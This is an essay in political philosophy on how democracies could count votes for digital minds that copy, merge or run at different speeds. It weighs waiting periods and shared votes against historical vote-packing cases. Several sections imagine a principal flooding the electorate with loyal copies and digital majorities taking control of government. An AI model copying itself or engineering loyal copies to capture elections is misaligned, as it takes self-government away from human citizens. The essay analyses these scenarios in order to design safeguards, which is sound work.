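All of these arguments change if a copy is the same person as the original. Suppose Shriya duplicates herself and the law gives the pair one vote between them. If Shriya-1 and Shriya-2 are two people, each has half the vote that every other citizen has. If they are one person in two places, that person has one vote like everyone else, and giving the pair two votes would be unequal because it would count one citizen twice.

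The simplest argument that the copies are two people is that they can differ. Shriya-1 can be working at the laboratory while Shriya-2 is asleep. If both were the original Shriya, they would be the same person, and it is odd for one person to be both asleep and at work. Someone who thinks of a person as a pattern can answer that a novel remains one novel when one printed copy is open and another is shut, but this answer weakens as Shriya-1 and Shriya-2 diverge.

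Schwitzgebel similarly finds that how bad a copy's death would be changes gradually. If Shriya-2 died the day after her creation, the loss would seem much smaller than an ordinary death, since someone with almost all of her memories would survive. The loss grows as her life and personality diverge from Shriya-1's. But he also considers duplicates who separated twenty years ago and have lived almost identical lives since. The spouse of one of them loves that particular person and would take little comfort in the survival of a lookalike. Perhaps a separate life makes someone a separate person even when it produces no difference in character.

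One could also let the minds decide. Schwitzgebel discusses a suggestion by Leonard Dung and Chris Register that some of these puzzles might be resolved by focusing on self-concern, roughly whose future a mind regards as its own. He objects that a very self-sacrificing mind might have too little self-concern to count as anyone, and that a deluded mind might have self-concern for a coffee mug. A voting rule based on self-concern could also be manipulated, because Robo-Elon could choose, before copying himself, whether his duplicates would think of themselves as separate people, and he would pick whichever answer gave him the most votes.

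Counting experiences would not settle the question either. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. If so, a bad law could cause a thousand identical copies to suffer a thousand times as much as one copy, even if they were all one person. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle might then favour giving that person extra power, while equal standing would still allow only one vote. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that closely related instances might share some rights and responsibilities, as we hold a person responsible today for what she did years ago. Their examples are intellectual property and reputation, and it is unclear whether copies could share a vote in the same way.

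"One person, one vote" assumes that we can count people, which has always been easy because each person has one body. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons a system is if it can copy itself and merge with its copies at will. They ask how many votes such a system should have and leave the question open.

A state has to decide by election day whether a copy counts as a separate citizen. Even if philosophers are evenly divided, giving a new copy half a vote would be wrong, because a separate person should get a full vote and a second instance of someone who has already voted should get none. The state will have to pick a date or a condition after which it treats copies as separate citizens, and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. A mistake about a copy that is one hour old matters much less than a mistake about one that has lived apart for ten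 years.

### Minds that split and merge

Copies might also merge again. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a mind that splits into a million on 1 November. The copies all vote for their favourite candidate on 2 November, then merge the next day into one mind that remembers all of their experiences. In the full draft of *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) calls such beings "fission-fusion monsters". He argues that they challenge any ethics of individual rights, because these rights require stable, countable people.

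A census on 2 November would find a million minds, each able to think and choose. But only one of them will live under the new government, so if power should match stakes, the million should have very little between them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also give a reason to doubt that they were ever a million persons. Rawls describes people as exercising their moral capacities over a complete life, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it is much less clear that something lasting a few minutes could be a person than that it could be sentient. A mind that exists separately for two days is presumably a borderline case.

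The dying patient is a difficulty for both arguments, because she is allowed to vote even if she is unlikely to live until the inauguration. Perhaps she differs from the million copies because she has already lived a whole life as a separate person, while they have lived separately for only two days and plan to stop. But if two hundred of them changed their minds on 3 November and went on living separately, a law that had ignored them would have denied two hundred lasting citizens a vote. Officials could identify them only after the election.

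Minds can also lose votes by merging. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention that their monster might merge with another one next door. If both were citizens, the merged mind would have one vote where its predecessors had two. Minds would have a reason to split before an election and to put off merging until after it. A state could weaken both incentives by counting minds over a long period instead of on one day.

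### Votes for fast and slow minds

Schwitzgebel asks how much of a vote a slow mind should have, and the same question arises for fast minds. During a government's four-year term, a mind at a tenth of human speed would experience about five months, and one at ten times human speed would experience forty years. If a mind's stake depends on how much life a decision affects, the fast mind has a hundred times as much at stake as the slow one. Under equal standing, each gets one vote, because both are equally subject to the law.

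A principal with a fixed amount of hardware could exploit either answer. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware, up to well above human speed. Suppose the same proportion holds for slow minds, and Robo-Elon has enough hardware to run ten minds at human speed.

| How he uses the hardware | Votes if each mind has one | Votes if weight follows speed |
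|---|---|---|
| 1 mind at ten times human speed | 1 | 10 |
| 10 minds at human speed | 10 | 10 |
| 100 minds at a tenth of human speed | 100 | 10 |

Weighting votes by speed removes the advantage of running minds slowly, but it gives every unit of hardware the same number of votes. A person could then buy more influence without making copies, by paying for the hardware to run his own mind faster. Political power would depend directly on wealth, which an equal vote is supposed to prevent.

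A simpler rule would give one vote to any mind that ran at human speed or faster for most of the year. This resembles Rawls's circle, with everyone inside it equal. But a digital mind might run slowly because it couldn't afford to run faster, and for that mind the rule would be a property qualification. Schwitzgebel also mentions minds that can pause or change speed at will, and these could run slowly while nobody was checking.

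### When the original citizens are outnumbered

Even if no one controls the copies and each votes sincerely and independently, the original human citizens could lose every vote that matters to them. Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital minds became an enormous majority of the population, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including over welfare payments and the system of property rights.

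How much humans lost would depend on whether the digital minds disagreed with one another. If there are nine digital voters for every human and all the humans want the same thing, the humans win when more than about 44.4% of the digital voters agree with them, so their votes can still decide fairly close contests. With 99 digital voters for every human, the figure rises to about 49.5%, and a united human vote matters only when the digital vote is almost exactly tied. Humans would still often be on the winning side in disputes that divided both groups. They would be in most danger where nearly all digital minds shared an interest that conflicted with theirs, for example over whether to use farmland for data centres.

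Christiano argues that equal votes alone do not treat persistent minorities as equals. These are groups that lose almost every vote and have to live in a society that others have designed. Humans who were consistently outvoted by a digital majority could therefore have a serious complaint, even if that majority had gained its position fairly. But a law that left ten million adult copies with one vote between them would also directly create a persistent minority.

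Shulman and Bostrom consider several ways to defend special privileges for humans and find problems with each. One defence is that humans currently have more power, and another is that communities may favour their own members. The second would also protect digital minds that had joined the community as advisers, factory workers or personal assistants, since we may have closer ties to them than to human strangers on another continent. They also ask whether favouring humans over equally capable digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy.

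Bostrom and Shulman are more hopeful about arrangements that protect humans without requiring them to rule. They suggest that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of natural resources and wealth, for example 10%. Because digital minds could make the economy vastly larger, humans might live extremely well on that share. But a hostile majority could change the property laws, so the guarantee would need protection from ordinary votes. They describe AI systems that could enforce permanent treaties and constitutions, including protections for minority rights, and acknowledge that the same technology could enforce tyranny.

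Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or live as two peoples under agreed terms. Separate legislatures would let each group govern its own affairs, and neither could outvote the other by growing. The two groups would still need a joint body to divide the electricity supply. If its seats were allocated by population, humans would be outnumbered again. Giving each group half the seats would prevent that, but one human could then count for as much as a thousand digital minds.

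## Making new copies wait before they vote

A waiting period would keep a single legislature and one vote per person, and would only delay each new copy's vote. Schwitzgebel considers it as a defence against Robo-Elon's million duplicates. Human children wait eighteen years, which seems excessive to him for minds that are already mature. He also considers seven years, which he describes as a typical wait for immigrants before they can apply for citizenship, but thinks that it "could still generate political chaos after a few election cycles".

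A waiting period for new copies could stop people from adding voters once they know how close an election is. It could also give copies time to form their own opinions, or to show that they are lasting members of the society whose laws they will help make. These aims call for waits of very different lengths, and a copy could wait seven years without meeting all of them.

### Voters made for one election

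Eighteenth-century English boroughs had a similar problem. In many of them the voters were freemen, who held trading and political privileges in the town. Most gained this status by birth or by completing an apprenticeship, but a town's corporation could also admit outsiders as a favour.

Durham's corporation had restricted the admission of new freemen since 1728. When one of the city's two members of Parliament died in 1761, the corporation dropped the restriction and admitted 215 "mushroom burgesses", as Victoria County History's *The city of Durham* (1928) calls them, in a city with about 1,050 electors. The poll lasted from 7 to 12 December, according to the poll book, *The poll at the election of a member to serve in Parliament* (1762). The new freemen's candidate, Ralph Gowland, beat John Lambton by 23 votes. Lambton's side petitioned the House of Commons, which gave Lambton the seat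 instead.

The petition corrected one result after the event. To prevent others like it, Parliament passed *An act to prevent occasional freemen from voting at elections*, which from 1763 made new freemen wait twelve months before voting. Anyone who voted too early forfeited £100, and an official who fraudulently backdated an admission forfeited £500. Candidates could inspect the admission records for a shilling.

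The Act's waiting period did not apply to people who became freemen by birth, marriage or apprenticeship. This exemption was safe because sons take years to grow up and apprentices take years to train, so nobody could add 215 of them between a member's death and the election to replace him. Robo-Elon could make that many copies in that time and call them his children, so a modern version of the Act would have to make copies wait even if he called them that. It would also need reliable records of when each copy was made, since the date on a computer file is easy to change.

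In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh tried to win control of Wasco County, Oregon, by bringing in voters. Before a November election for two of the three seats on the county's governing body, they bused several thousand homeless people from cities around the country to Rajneeshpuram, the commune they had built on a ranch there. The county clerk stopped accepting new registrations and required applicants to attend individual eligibility hearings. The plan failed, and most of the newcomers soon left. Two years later, Oregon's voters approved a rule that people must register at least twenty days before an election.

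A one-year wait would probably have defeated the commune's plan, because the commune had to feed and house thousands of strangers whose votes it could not rely on. But Robo-Elon's copies would already agree with him and might earn their own living. A waiting period also would not stop a group from reducing the number of opposing voters. The commune's members poisoned salad bars in the county's largest town, making 751 people ill, as a trial run for keeping other residents away from the polls.

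A waiting period makes late information less useful. Robo-Elon needed 80,000 copies for a 98% chance of winning when he could wait for polls with an error of one percentage point. If he has to make the copies years earlier, when a forecast of the same 48% has an error of five points, he needs 240,000 for the same chance. Having to make three times as many might deter him while copies are expensive.

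A waiting period would also shift the rush to register copies from just before the election to just before the cutoff. If Robo-Elon registers his copies on the last day that qualifies them for the 2040 election, a rival who notices the next day cannot add her own in time. But she would have seven years to campaign for a change in the law, and this warning may be the greatest benefit of a long wait.

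### A principal who plans ahead

The 1763 Act did not stop people from packing a borough with voters well before an election. In 1769 Sir Robert Bernard set out to break the Duke of Bedford's influence over the town of Bedford. According to *National and local politics, 1768–1774* (2023), he needed the corporation to appoint huge numbers of freemen loyal to him. Freemen from London had proved unreliable in the 1768 election, so he recruited men from his native Huntingdonshire, who were easier to control. The corporation created more than five hundred freemen that year, and they had long since completed their twelve-month wait when Bernard's brother-in-law stood for the seat with their support in 1774.

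The next duke copied the method. He had 220 freemen created in 1789, in time for the general election the following June, according to *June 1790*, a page from ECPPEC, a research project on eighteenth-century elections. That was equal to about a fifth of the 1,148 people who voted. Bernard and the duke each had to use existing adults and persuade a corporation to admit them. A principal with a stored mind could make copies of it instead, and would not need a corporation's approval.

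Suppose one person starts with 1,000 loyal copies that can already vote, and each copy splits in two once a year. After ten years there are 1,024,000. A seven-year wait delays the day they can all vote until year seventeen but doesn't prevent it. Each extra year of waiting gives the existing voters one more year before that happens.

Schwitzgebel's limit of one split a year prevents Robo-Elon from turning one mind into a million in an afternoon, but it does not prevent this doubling, which results from splitting once a year. Schwitzgebel points out that human babies cannot have babies of their own for at least fifteen to twenty years. A legislature could imitate that delay by making copies wait before they split as well as before they vote. The table compares the rules, assuming that every mind survives and splits as often as the law allows.

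| Year | Votes with no wait | Votes if copies wait seven years to vote | Votes if copies wait seven years to vote and to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 17 | 131,072,000 | 1,024,000 | 17,000 |

Under the strictest rule, the lineage passes a million votes in year 35. Its voting strength then grows by about 26% a year, doubling roughly every three years, which is still far faster than any human population grows. The rule would also regulate reproduction, so enforcing it would require finding out what is running on private computers, which is difficult.

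A patient principal would lose little from the wait once his first copies had qualified. If he makes a new batch every year, a new batch reaches voting age every year from then on, and the earlier ones can keep voting. Bernard's freemen could likewise vote in Bedford for the rest of their lives. The wait hinders a principal who cares about one particular election more than one who wants to control the government for decades.

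### Time to form other opinions

One participant in the online discussion of ems suggested that new copies should wait a moderate period before voting, so that they would have time to diverge from the original. A reply compared this wait to childhood. If the state uses time as a proxy for divergence, it doesn't have to examine anyone's mind or decide how different two copies should be.

But children start with no political opinions and acquire many of theirs outside the home. Shriya-2 starts with an adult's opinions, and adults' party loyalties tend to be fairly stable. After a year at home with a baby, she might differ from Shriya-1 in most of the ways that matter to her friends and still support the same party. A one-year wait may therefore be more than enough to establish that she is a separate person, but seven years may be too few to make her vote unpredictable.

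Suppose that after seven years of separate life, the chance that each of Robo-Elon's copies votes his way had fallen from 100% to 75%. He would then need about twice as many copies to make up any given vote deficit, but he could still win. Existing voters would be much safer if the copies turned against him together, as they might over a wealth tax.

Robo-Elon could try to keep his copies alike by giving them the same work, companions and news. In Schwitzgebel's example, duplicates who lead almost identical lives are still alike after twenty years, which is longer than any wait he considers. Engineered loyalty may never fade if its designers have made the copies want to preserve it, or can correct any copy that starts to drift. Waiting would therefore do most to free copies whose principal had made no effort to keep them loyal, but other voters have less reason to fear those copies than ones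 deliberately kept loyal.

### Becoming a lasting member

A short wait would stop a mind from gaining votes by splitting into a million just before an election and merging just after it. If the wait were a month, none of the temporary minds could vote, but any that chose to go on living separately would soon qualify, so officials would not have to guess which ones would last.

The arguments for a longer wait come mostly from debates about immigration. *Why Voting Rights Matter* (Ceva and Mazzola, 2026) reviews them without trying to settle how soon immigrants should vote. One is that newcomers may not speak the language or know the parties, so they might need time to learn what they are voting on. Another is that people who will soon leave may have little reason to vote responsibly on pensions or energy policy, whose effects last for decades.

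A copy already knows the language and remembers every election that its original followed. The concern that new voters may soon leave applies better to some copies, since a principal might plan to delete his copies after the election. But past residence is only indirect evidence of how long a voter will stay. A copy that has existed for seven years might be scheduled for deletion tomorrow, and Shriya-2 might already plan on her first day to raise her child to adulthood.

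The US Supreme Court took a similar view of long waits in *Dunn v. Blumstein* (1972). James Blumstein moved to Nashville in June 1970 to teach law, and officials refused to register him because Tennessee required voters to have lived in the state for a year and in the county for three months. The state said the rule prevented fraud and produced better-informed voters. The Court replied that someone willing to lie about living in Tennessee could as easily lie about having lived there for a year. It also found the rule much too crude as a test of knowledge, because it excluded well-informed newcomers and let ignorant long-term residents vote.

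The Court accepted that a state could require genuine residence and needed some time to check it, and said that thirty days appeared ample. The next year it allowed Arizona fifty days. Its reasoning would support making copies wait for weeks while officials confirmed that each one existed and had registered only once. But the Court also held that a state may not exclude people because of how they might vote, which could make a waiting period hard to defend if a legislature imposed it because it feared the copies' politics.

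The comparison is limited, however, because Blumstein was already an American citizen and the decision relied partly on his right to move between states. His case also did not involve the danger that someone could create a million voters with the same opinions and register them all in one city. A court considering copies would have to weigh that danger and might accept a longer wait because of it.

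### Which mind waits, and by which clock

If Shriya duplicates herself and both minds run on the same kind of hardware, a law that makes "the copy" wait needs a way to identify the copy. Both have the same memories, including the memory of having voted before. Officials could treat the mind that kept running on the old machine as the original, but that rule would not work if both started on new machines. The choice matters to the two of them, but it does not affect the takeover, because one votes and the other waits either way. Tossing a coin would at least treat them alike, since neither has a better claim to Shriya's place on the register.

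The law would also have to distinguish copying a mind from restoring one. Schwitzgebel describes AI people who keep backups and install them in a new robot body when the old body dies. If every restored backup counted as a new copy, Shriya would lose her vote for seven years after a fatal accident. The law could let the vote pass to the restored mind as long as the old one was no longer running.

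That exception would need safeguards. Robo-Elon could have a million different, harmless minds made and registered, wait seven years, and then overwrite each with a copy of himself, killing them but keeping their votes. This resembles the sale of shelf companies, which someone registers and leaves idle so that a buyer can acquire a company with a history. To prevent this, a voting register would have to track when each mind began, not just when its account or robot body did.

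He could also leave ordinary copies paused for seven years. They would cost almost nothing to keep, and they would wake up on election day with the same opinions they had when he made them. Measuring the wait in subjective time, the amount of life a copy has experienced, would prevent this, but fast minds could then finish the wait sooner, as the table shows.

| Speed compared with a human | Life experienced during seven calendar years | Calendar time needed to experience seven years |
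|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 26 days | 700 years |
| One tenth | 8.4 months | 70 years |
| Equal | 7 years | 7 years |
| Ten times | 70 years | 8.4 months |
| A hundred times | 700 years | 26 days |

If the waiting period were measured in calendar time, Robo-Elon would run his copies slowly to save money. He would run them fast if it were measured in the time they experience, and could have a million qualified voters less than a month after making them. This would save him nothing on computing, because faster minds need more hardware, but he could again wait for the polls before making the copies.

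Requiring both seven calendar years and seven years of experience would close both routes. Each copy would need as much computing as a human-speed mind uses in seven years, and the person making the copies would have to start at least seven years ahead. The combined rule would also be harsh on minds that aren't trying to take over. A mind that could only afford to run at a tenth of human speed would wait seventy years for its vote. One that ran at ten times human speed would get its vote after seven calendar years, but would experience the wait as seventy years.

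### Adults without a vote

Children are the most familiar example of citizens who have to wait to vote. People mostly accept this because young children cannot yet judge what they would be voting on. Everyone also starts life as a child, so over a lifetime the rule treats all citizens alike. But a copy of a sixty-year-old has that person's judgement and remembers already waiting eighteen years, and only copies would have to wait again. Children also usually have parents who care about them and can vote with their interests in mind, whereas a copy's interests may conflict with its principal's.

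Resident immigrants are a closer comparison, because they are adults who pay taxes and obey laws they had no part in making. But most of them chose to move, and many can still vote in their country of origin or return to it, while a new copy has no other country. A waiting period might also be the main protection against copies suddenly changing the electorate. It usually isn't for immigrants, because the state can limit how many enter.

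Ceva and Mazzola argue that voting gives citizens a shared authority over one another, and that people without a vote are cut off from that relationship even if they can protest and campaign. They think democratic theory rules out permanently excluding immigrants, and most probably rules out protracted exclusion too, unless one of the recognised arguments against giving them the vote applies. One such argument is that a large, sudden influx could swamp the electorate. That argument would apply to Robo-Elon's million copies but not to Shriya-2, who would have to wait just as long under a uniform rule.

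A legislature could exempt the first copy in each lineage. This would help Shriya-2 and add at most one immediate vote for each original mind. Exempting one copy of every mind each year would be unsafe, since a lineage could then double its votes annually without any delay. A legislature could also let copies vote in local elections while they wait, as some places allow resident non-citizens to do. That would give copies a say in how their area is run, but a principal could concentrate his copies in one small county, as the Rajneeshpuram commune tried to do with its guests.

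A seven-year wait would exclude most of a fast-growing lineage from voting. If a lineage doubles every year, only members that existed seven years ago could vote, and the lineage was then 1/128 of its present size. More than 99% of its members would therefore have no vote at any given time, even though each would eventually get one. If copies also had to wait seven years before splitting, about a fifth of the lineage could vote, because a larger share of its members would be older.

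Existing voters could also extend the copies' wait. If a million copies were nearing the end of their seven years, those voters could see from the register that they were about to lose their majority. They could then raise the wait to fourteen years, and later raise it again, while still calling the exclusion temporary. A constitutional limit on the wait would protect the copies from this, but Robo-Elon would then know exactly when he would have a majority.

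## Dividing one vote among a mind and its copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who make duplicates might have to share "their own voting power with the copies they create". Robo-Elon could then never get a majority by copying himself, because each copy's voting power would come out of the vote he already has. Shulman and Bostrom don't say how large the shares should be or what should happen to them later.

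A participant in the online discussion of ems proposed a more general form of the rule. Everyone who has a vote today would keep it. When someone makes a copy, biological or electronic, the two would split the original's voting power, so the total would stay the same. If copies start out with their original's opinions, the political balance would change only when somebody changes their mind.

*3. Uploading*, a post on LessWrong, reaches a similar rule by counting people as they were before they became software. Every biological human has one vote. If a scan destroys her brain, her emulation inherits the vote. If she survives the scan, she and the emulation share it, and any later copies divide it further. The post treats human rights and moral worth the same way, dividing one person's worth among all the copies.

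Dividing one person's moral worth among copies is much harder to defend than dividing one vote. If a thousand copies of Shriya shared one person's worth equally, a rescuer who could save either nine hundred of them or one stranger should save the stranger. It is also hard to see what a thousandth of a right not to be tortured would be. A vote is easier to divide because it is a share of control over a joint decision. A legislature could divide it while protecting each copy fully in every other respect.

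### Why copying would change no result

In the earlier election, Robo-Elon was losing by 40,000 votes and could win with 40,001 loyal copies. If he and those copies had to share one vote, each of the 40,002 minds would have 1/40,002 of a vote. They would all vote his way, but their shares would add up to only one vote, as they would with a million copies, so he would still lose by 40,000.

Copying also leaves the result unchanged when the shares are unequal or the copies are themselves copied, as long as every copy votes as the original would have. If a mind with voting power w splits into several minds whose shares add up to w, its candidate still gets w. If one of those minds splits again, its copies divide its share in the same way, so the candidates' totals don't change.

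Copies that disagree with Robo-Elon would reduce his influence. If a fraction p of his lineage's single vote goes to his candidate and the rest to the opponent, the lineage adds 2p − 1 to his candidate's margin, which is at most the one vote he had alone. He therefore has no reason to create copies to gain votes, and legislators who expect the rule to last can ignore his threat to do so.

The rule also removes any gain from splitting just before an election and merging just after it, because a million temporary minds would share one vote.

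### Ways to divide the vote

The simplest version gives every living member of a lineage an equal share of the vote and recalculates the shares whenever the lineage grows. But this lets one member outvote the others by copying herself. Suppose Shriya-1 and Shriya-2 have half a vote each and disagree about politics. If Shriya-2 makes 998 copies of herself, the lineage has 1,000 members. Shriya-1's share falls to a thousandth of a vote, although she has made no copies, and Shriya-2 and her copies hold the rest.

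A better rule would have each mind divide only its own share. Shriya-1 would then keep her half whatever Shriya-2 did. But if a mind gives half its remaining share to each new copy, earlier copies get more. A mind that starts with one vote and makes ten copies one after another gives 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second and 1/1,024 to the tenth, and keeps 1/1,024 for itself. The first copy has 512 times as much voting power as the original just because it was made first. If the mind had made all ten at once and divided its vote equally, each of the eleven would have 1/11.

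The law could also let the creator decide how to divide the vote. Robo-Elon might keep 0.9 of a vote and give ten copies 0.01 each. If all ten later turned against him, he would still outvote them by nine to one, whereas with equal shares they would outvote him by ten to one. He could also give them nothing, and the lineage would still have one vote. Keeping the total constant protects other voters but not the copies, so the law would also need to guarantee each copy a minimum share.

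A lineage could also hold an internal ballot. Suppose a lineage of 1,000 splits 600 to 400. If it casts one whole vote for the majority's candidate, that candidate's margin rises by one. If it casts 0.6 for that candidate and 0.4 for the other, the margin rises by 0.2, as if each member had a thousandth of a vote. Casting a whole vote spares officials from counting fractions, but it gives the minority's share to a candidate they oppose. Robo-Elon would like the whole-vote version, because 501 loyal members out of 1,000 would be enough to control the vote.

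The table shows what happens to Shriya-1 under these rules after Shriya-2 makes her 998 copies, if the whole branch votes against her.

| Rule | Vote for Shriya-1's candidate | Vote for the branch's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for the whole lineage | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Each mind divides only its own share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Original Shriya fixed the shares at 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Internal ballot for one whole vote | 0 | 1 |

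Fractional votes would also make it harder to keep ballots secret. If only one voter in a district has 1/1,024 of a vote, anyone who sees that weight in the count knows how she voted, and a principal could use this to check on his copies. If a lineage held an internal ballot and reported only the total, individual choices would stay hidden unless the members were unanimous. Officials could also combine the fractions from many lineages before publishing any results.

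### When members die or merge

Suppose Shriya-2 dies in an accident. If her half of the vote lapses, Shriya-1 will have only half a vote for the rest of her life, despite being the only version left. It seems fairer to return the share to the survivors. But Robo-Elon could then gain by deleting copies that disagreed with him. In the lineage that splits 600 to 400, deleting the 400 would raise his margin from 0.2 votes to 1 if the survivors received their shares, or to 0.6 if the shares lapsed. A gain of less than one vote probably wouldn't motivate him to kill 400 people, but he might have other reasons to want them gone, and the law shouldn't reward him for killing them. Courts in many countries stop murderers from inheriting from their victims, and a similar rule could apply to votes.

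The law would also have to ignore copies that aren't running. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least once every five subjective minutes. If stored copies received equal shares, an em that ran at human speed and saved a copy every five minutes would go from a whole vote to 1/289 of one in a day.

When two members of a lineage merge, the law can add their shares. *3. Uploading* suggests that copies could merge after minutes or even months apart, so such mergers might be common. Mergers between lineages are harder to handle. If Shriya-2 merged with a neighbour who had a whole vote, the merged mind would have one and a half votes, and a mind that absorbed a thousand neighbours could have a thousand. A cap of one vote per mind would prevent this, but voters would lose political power by merging.

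### Copies who have lived apart for twenty years

The divided vote is hardest to justify for copies who have led separate lives for a long time. Suppose a thousand copies of one mind have spent twenty years in different jobs, with different families and different opinions. Each would still have a thousandth of a vote, so if they all lived in the same town, two other residents could outvote all thousand of them.

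The copies may all have been one person on their first day, but that is very hard to believe after twenty years. If they have also come to disagree about politics, the rule no longer protects anyone from their principal. They pay taxes and obey the law like their neighbours but have almost no say in making it, and unlike copies in a waiting period, they can't expect this to change.

In the comments on *3. Uploading*, its author makes an argument that counts against his own rule. He thinks technologically advanced societies have to be fairly egalitarian, because even a few disaffected people with the right skills could do enormous damage. A thousand skilled adults who share one vote could easily become disaffected. A commenter replies that troublesome uploads could be powered down or copied less often. Powering them down might keep the peace, but it would mean suspending or killing citizens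 for objecting to their lack of political power.

A natural fix is to let each copy's share grow steadily to a full vote over twenty years. The thousand copies would then become equal citizens, but so would a million loyal ones. After only one year, each of Robo-Elon's million copies would have about a twentieth of a vote, giving them about 50,000 votes in total, enough to overcome his deficit of 40,000. Under a twenty-year waiting period, they would have no votes until the twenty years were over.

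The law could keep the shares at their starting level for fifteen years and raise them over the next five. This would remove the early gain, but Robo-Elon would still have a million votes in year twenty. Another option is to let a lineage's total voting power grow only as fast as a growing human population. At 2% a year, a lineage that started with one vote would have about one and a half after twenty years. That would stop Robo-Elon, but a thousand copies who had become strangers to one another would also have to share about one and a half votes.

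### Stolen minds

Dividing the vote would also let a criminal take away someone's political power by copying her. If a thief steals Shriya's mind and runs 999 copies, and the vote is split equally, she is left with a thousandth of a vote. If her share instead halves each time she is copied, ten copies reduce it to 1/1,024.

Unaltered copies that could vote would still vote as Shriya does, so the theft would hurt her without changing the election. But if the thief kept them locked inside his own computers, her candidate would lose 0.999 of a vote. He could have a larger effect with just one copy by altering it. If that copy had half of Shriya's vote, it could cancel the half she kept. Her candidate's margin would then fall by one vote, as it would if an ordinary electorate gained one voter loyal to the thief.

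Robo-Elon could therefore overturn his deficit of 40,000 by stealing and altering one copy from each of 40,001 digital opponents, the same number of copies he needed when every copy had a full vote. He would have to break into 40,001 other minds instead of duplicating his own, and the method would not work on human opponents unless he could scan their brains. But dividing the vote would no longer guarantee that copying leaves results unchanged, because the altered copies would not vote like the minds they came from.

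Hanson expects most ems to fear mind theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating digital minds could amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. An election law that took votes from the victims would add to the harm.

Lawmakers could exempt involuntary copying, so that Shriya kept her whole vote, but they would then have to decide what the stolen copies got. If each copy received a full vote, Robo-Elon could have an accomplice "steal" him a million times. Giving the copies no vote would disenfranchise a million people because of a crime in which they were victims too.

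A third option is to make the thief share his own vote with the copies he made. Shriya would lose nothing, and Robo-Elon would gain nothing by staging a theft. But the copies would have only tiny shares, and a foreign thief or a company would have no vote to divide. Officials would also have to identify the thief. Bostrom and Shulman note that investigators can sometimes trace cyberattacks today, but that it is unclear whether tracing them will become easier or harder.

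### New minds and near-copies

Robo-Elon could avoid the rule by building a million new minds that want what he wants but aren't copied from anyone. If each counts as an original, each gets a whole vote. He could also copy his own mind and randomly change whatever doesn't affect its politics, such as its favourite colour, until the result no longer counts as a copy.

Descent is not always clear, even when nobody is cheating. Emma, the emulation in Bradley and Saad's example, comes from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She could take a small part of each volunteer's vote, or none. *3. Uploading* suggests that an upload could instead be a general model of human behaviour, trained further on records of a particular person. Two such uploads might share most of their structure while simulating strangers. If shared structure made them copies, nearly all uploads of this kind would belong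 to one lineage and share one vote. If the law defined copies only by whose records they were trained on, a principal could make minds from a million people's records and train the same politics into all of them.

One way to close the loophole is to make creators share their votes with every mind they make, whether or not it is a copy. Shulman and Bostrom's version already reduces the creator's voting power, though their example is a person duplicating herself. Under the broader rule, a billionaire who built a million loyal minds would have one vote to share with all of them. But Emma's maker is a company, which has no vote to share, so she would get none. No digital mind could ever add a vote to the electorate, however it was made and however independent it became.

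Two humans who raise three children to adulthood become a family with five votes. Under the rule, if two digital minds make three copies between them, all five share two votes, or 0.4 each on average. Minds that can reproduce only by copying would therefore lose political power within a generation of ordinary family life, which never happens to humans. A supporter of the rule can reply that human children are slow to raise and hard to predict, but an exemption on those grounds should also cover a digital child that was just as slow and unpredictable.

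A forum proposal would give a whole vote to each mind that was about as slow, expensive and unpredictable to create as a human child is to raise. Officials would need to verify the unpredictability, because someone could run a thousand trial minds in private, learn which upbringing produced supporters of his, and then openly raise a million others the same way.

Another suggestion is to give each distinct model one vote to divide among all its instances and successors. This would stop a company from getting a new vote with every software update, but it would not stop Robo-Elon from ordering a thousand models from a thousand different companies. A completely new model might have as good a claim to be a separate citizen as Emma has.

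### Landowners who split their freeholds

British landowners multiplied their votes in a similar way. From the fifteenth century, a man could vote in an English county election if he held freehold land worth at least forty shillings a year. A landowner could divide a large estate into many qualifying plots and put each in the name of a friend or employee. Voting was public until 1872, so the landowner could see whether they voted as he wished. In the eighteenth century, some landowners transferred the titles just before an election and took them back right after it.

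The *Parliamentary Elections Act 1695* declared such transfers void if their purpose was to "multiply Voices", and allowed only one vote for any one house. It also gave the vote on land held in trust to the person in possession, unless the trustee actually possessed the land or received its rents. Dividing one vote among a mind and its copies resembles the limit of one vote per house, since both rules fix the total regardless of how many people share the house or how many copies the mind has. Neither rule requires officials to prove why someone divided a house or made copies.

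In 1712 Parliament tried a harsher rule for county elections. If a landowner transferred a plot to create a voter, and the voter privately agreed to give it back, the agreement was void and the voter could keep the land. A landowner therefore risked losing the land he transferred to each nominal voter. A law on digital minds could similarly cancel any hold that a principal had over his copies, including ownership of the computers they ran on. But copies that sincerely shared his opinions would still vote for him after they were free.

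These laws did not end the practice. Parliament had to legislate against it again for boroughs in 1867 and for counties in 1884, and even then the nominal voters already on the register kept their votes for life. The limit of one vote per house also did not stop a patron who owned many houses from controlling many votes. In some boroughs the right to vote came with particular plots of land, and a patron who had bought most of them could lend each to a different supporter on election day. He was much like a principal who owns a thousand separate minds. Parliament repealed these sections of the *Parliamentary Elections Act 1695* in 1948, long after most adults could vote without owning property.

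### Registers and inspections

Dividing a vote would require a register of descent that records when each mind began, which mind or minds it came from, what share of a vote it has, and whether it is still running. When a mind split, officials would close its entry and open new ones whose shares added up to the original share. Anyone could then check the arithmetic without knowing anything else about the minds.

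Officials would have to stop people from changing the entries later. Under an Irish election law reproduced in *The Nineteenth Year of George II*, the county clerk had to give the treasurer a true copy of his registry every session, so that altering one record would leave the other intact. The same law replaced an oath in an earlier Act against fraudulently transferring land to multiply votes. Digital records would make duplicates much cheaper to keep, but neither a duplicate nor an oath would reveal that an entry was false from the start.

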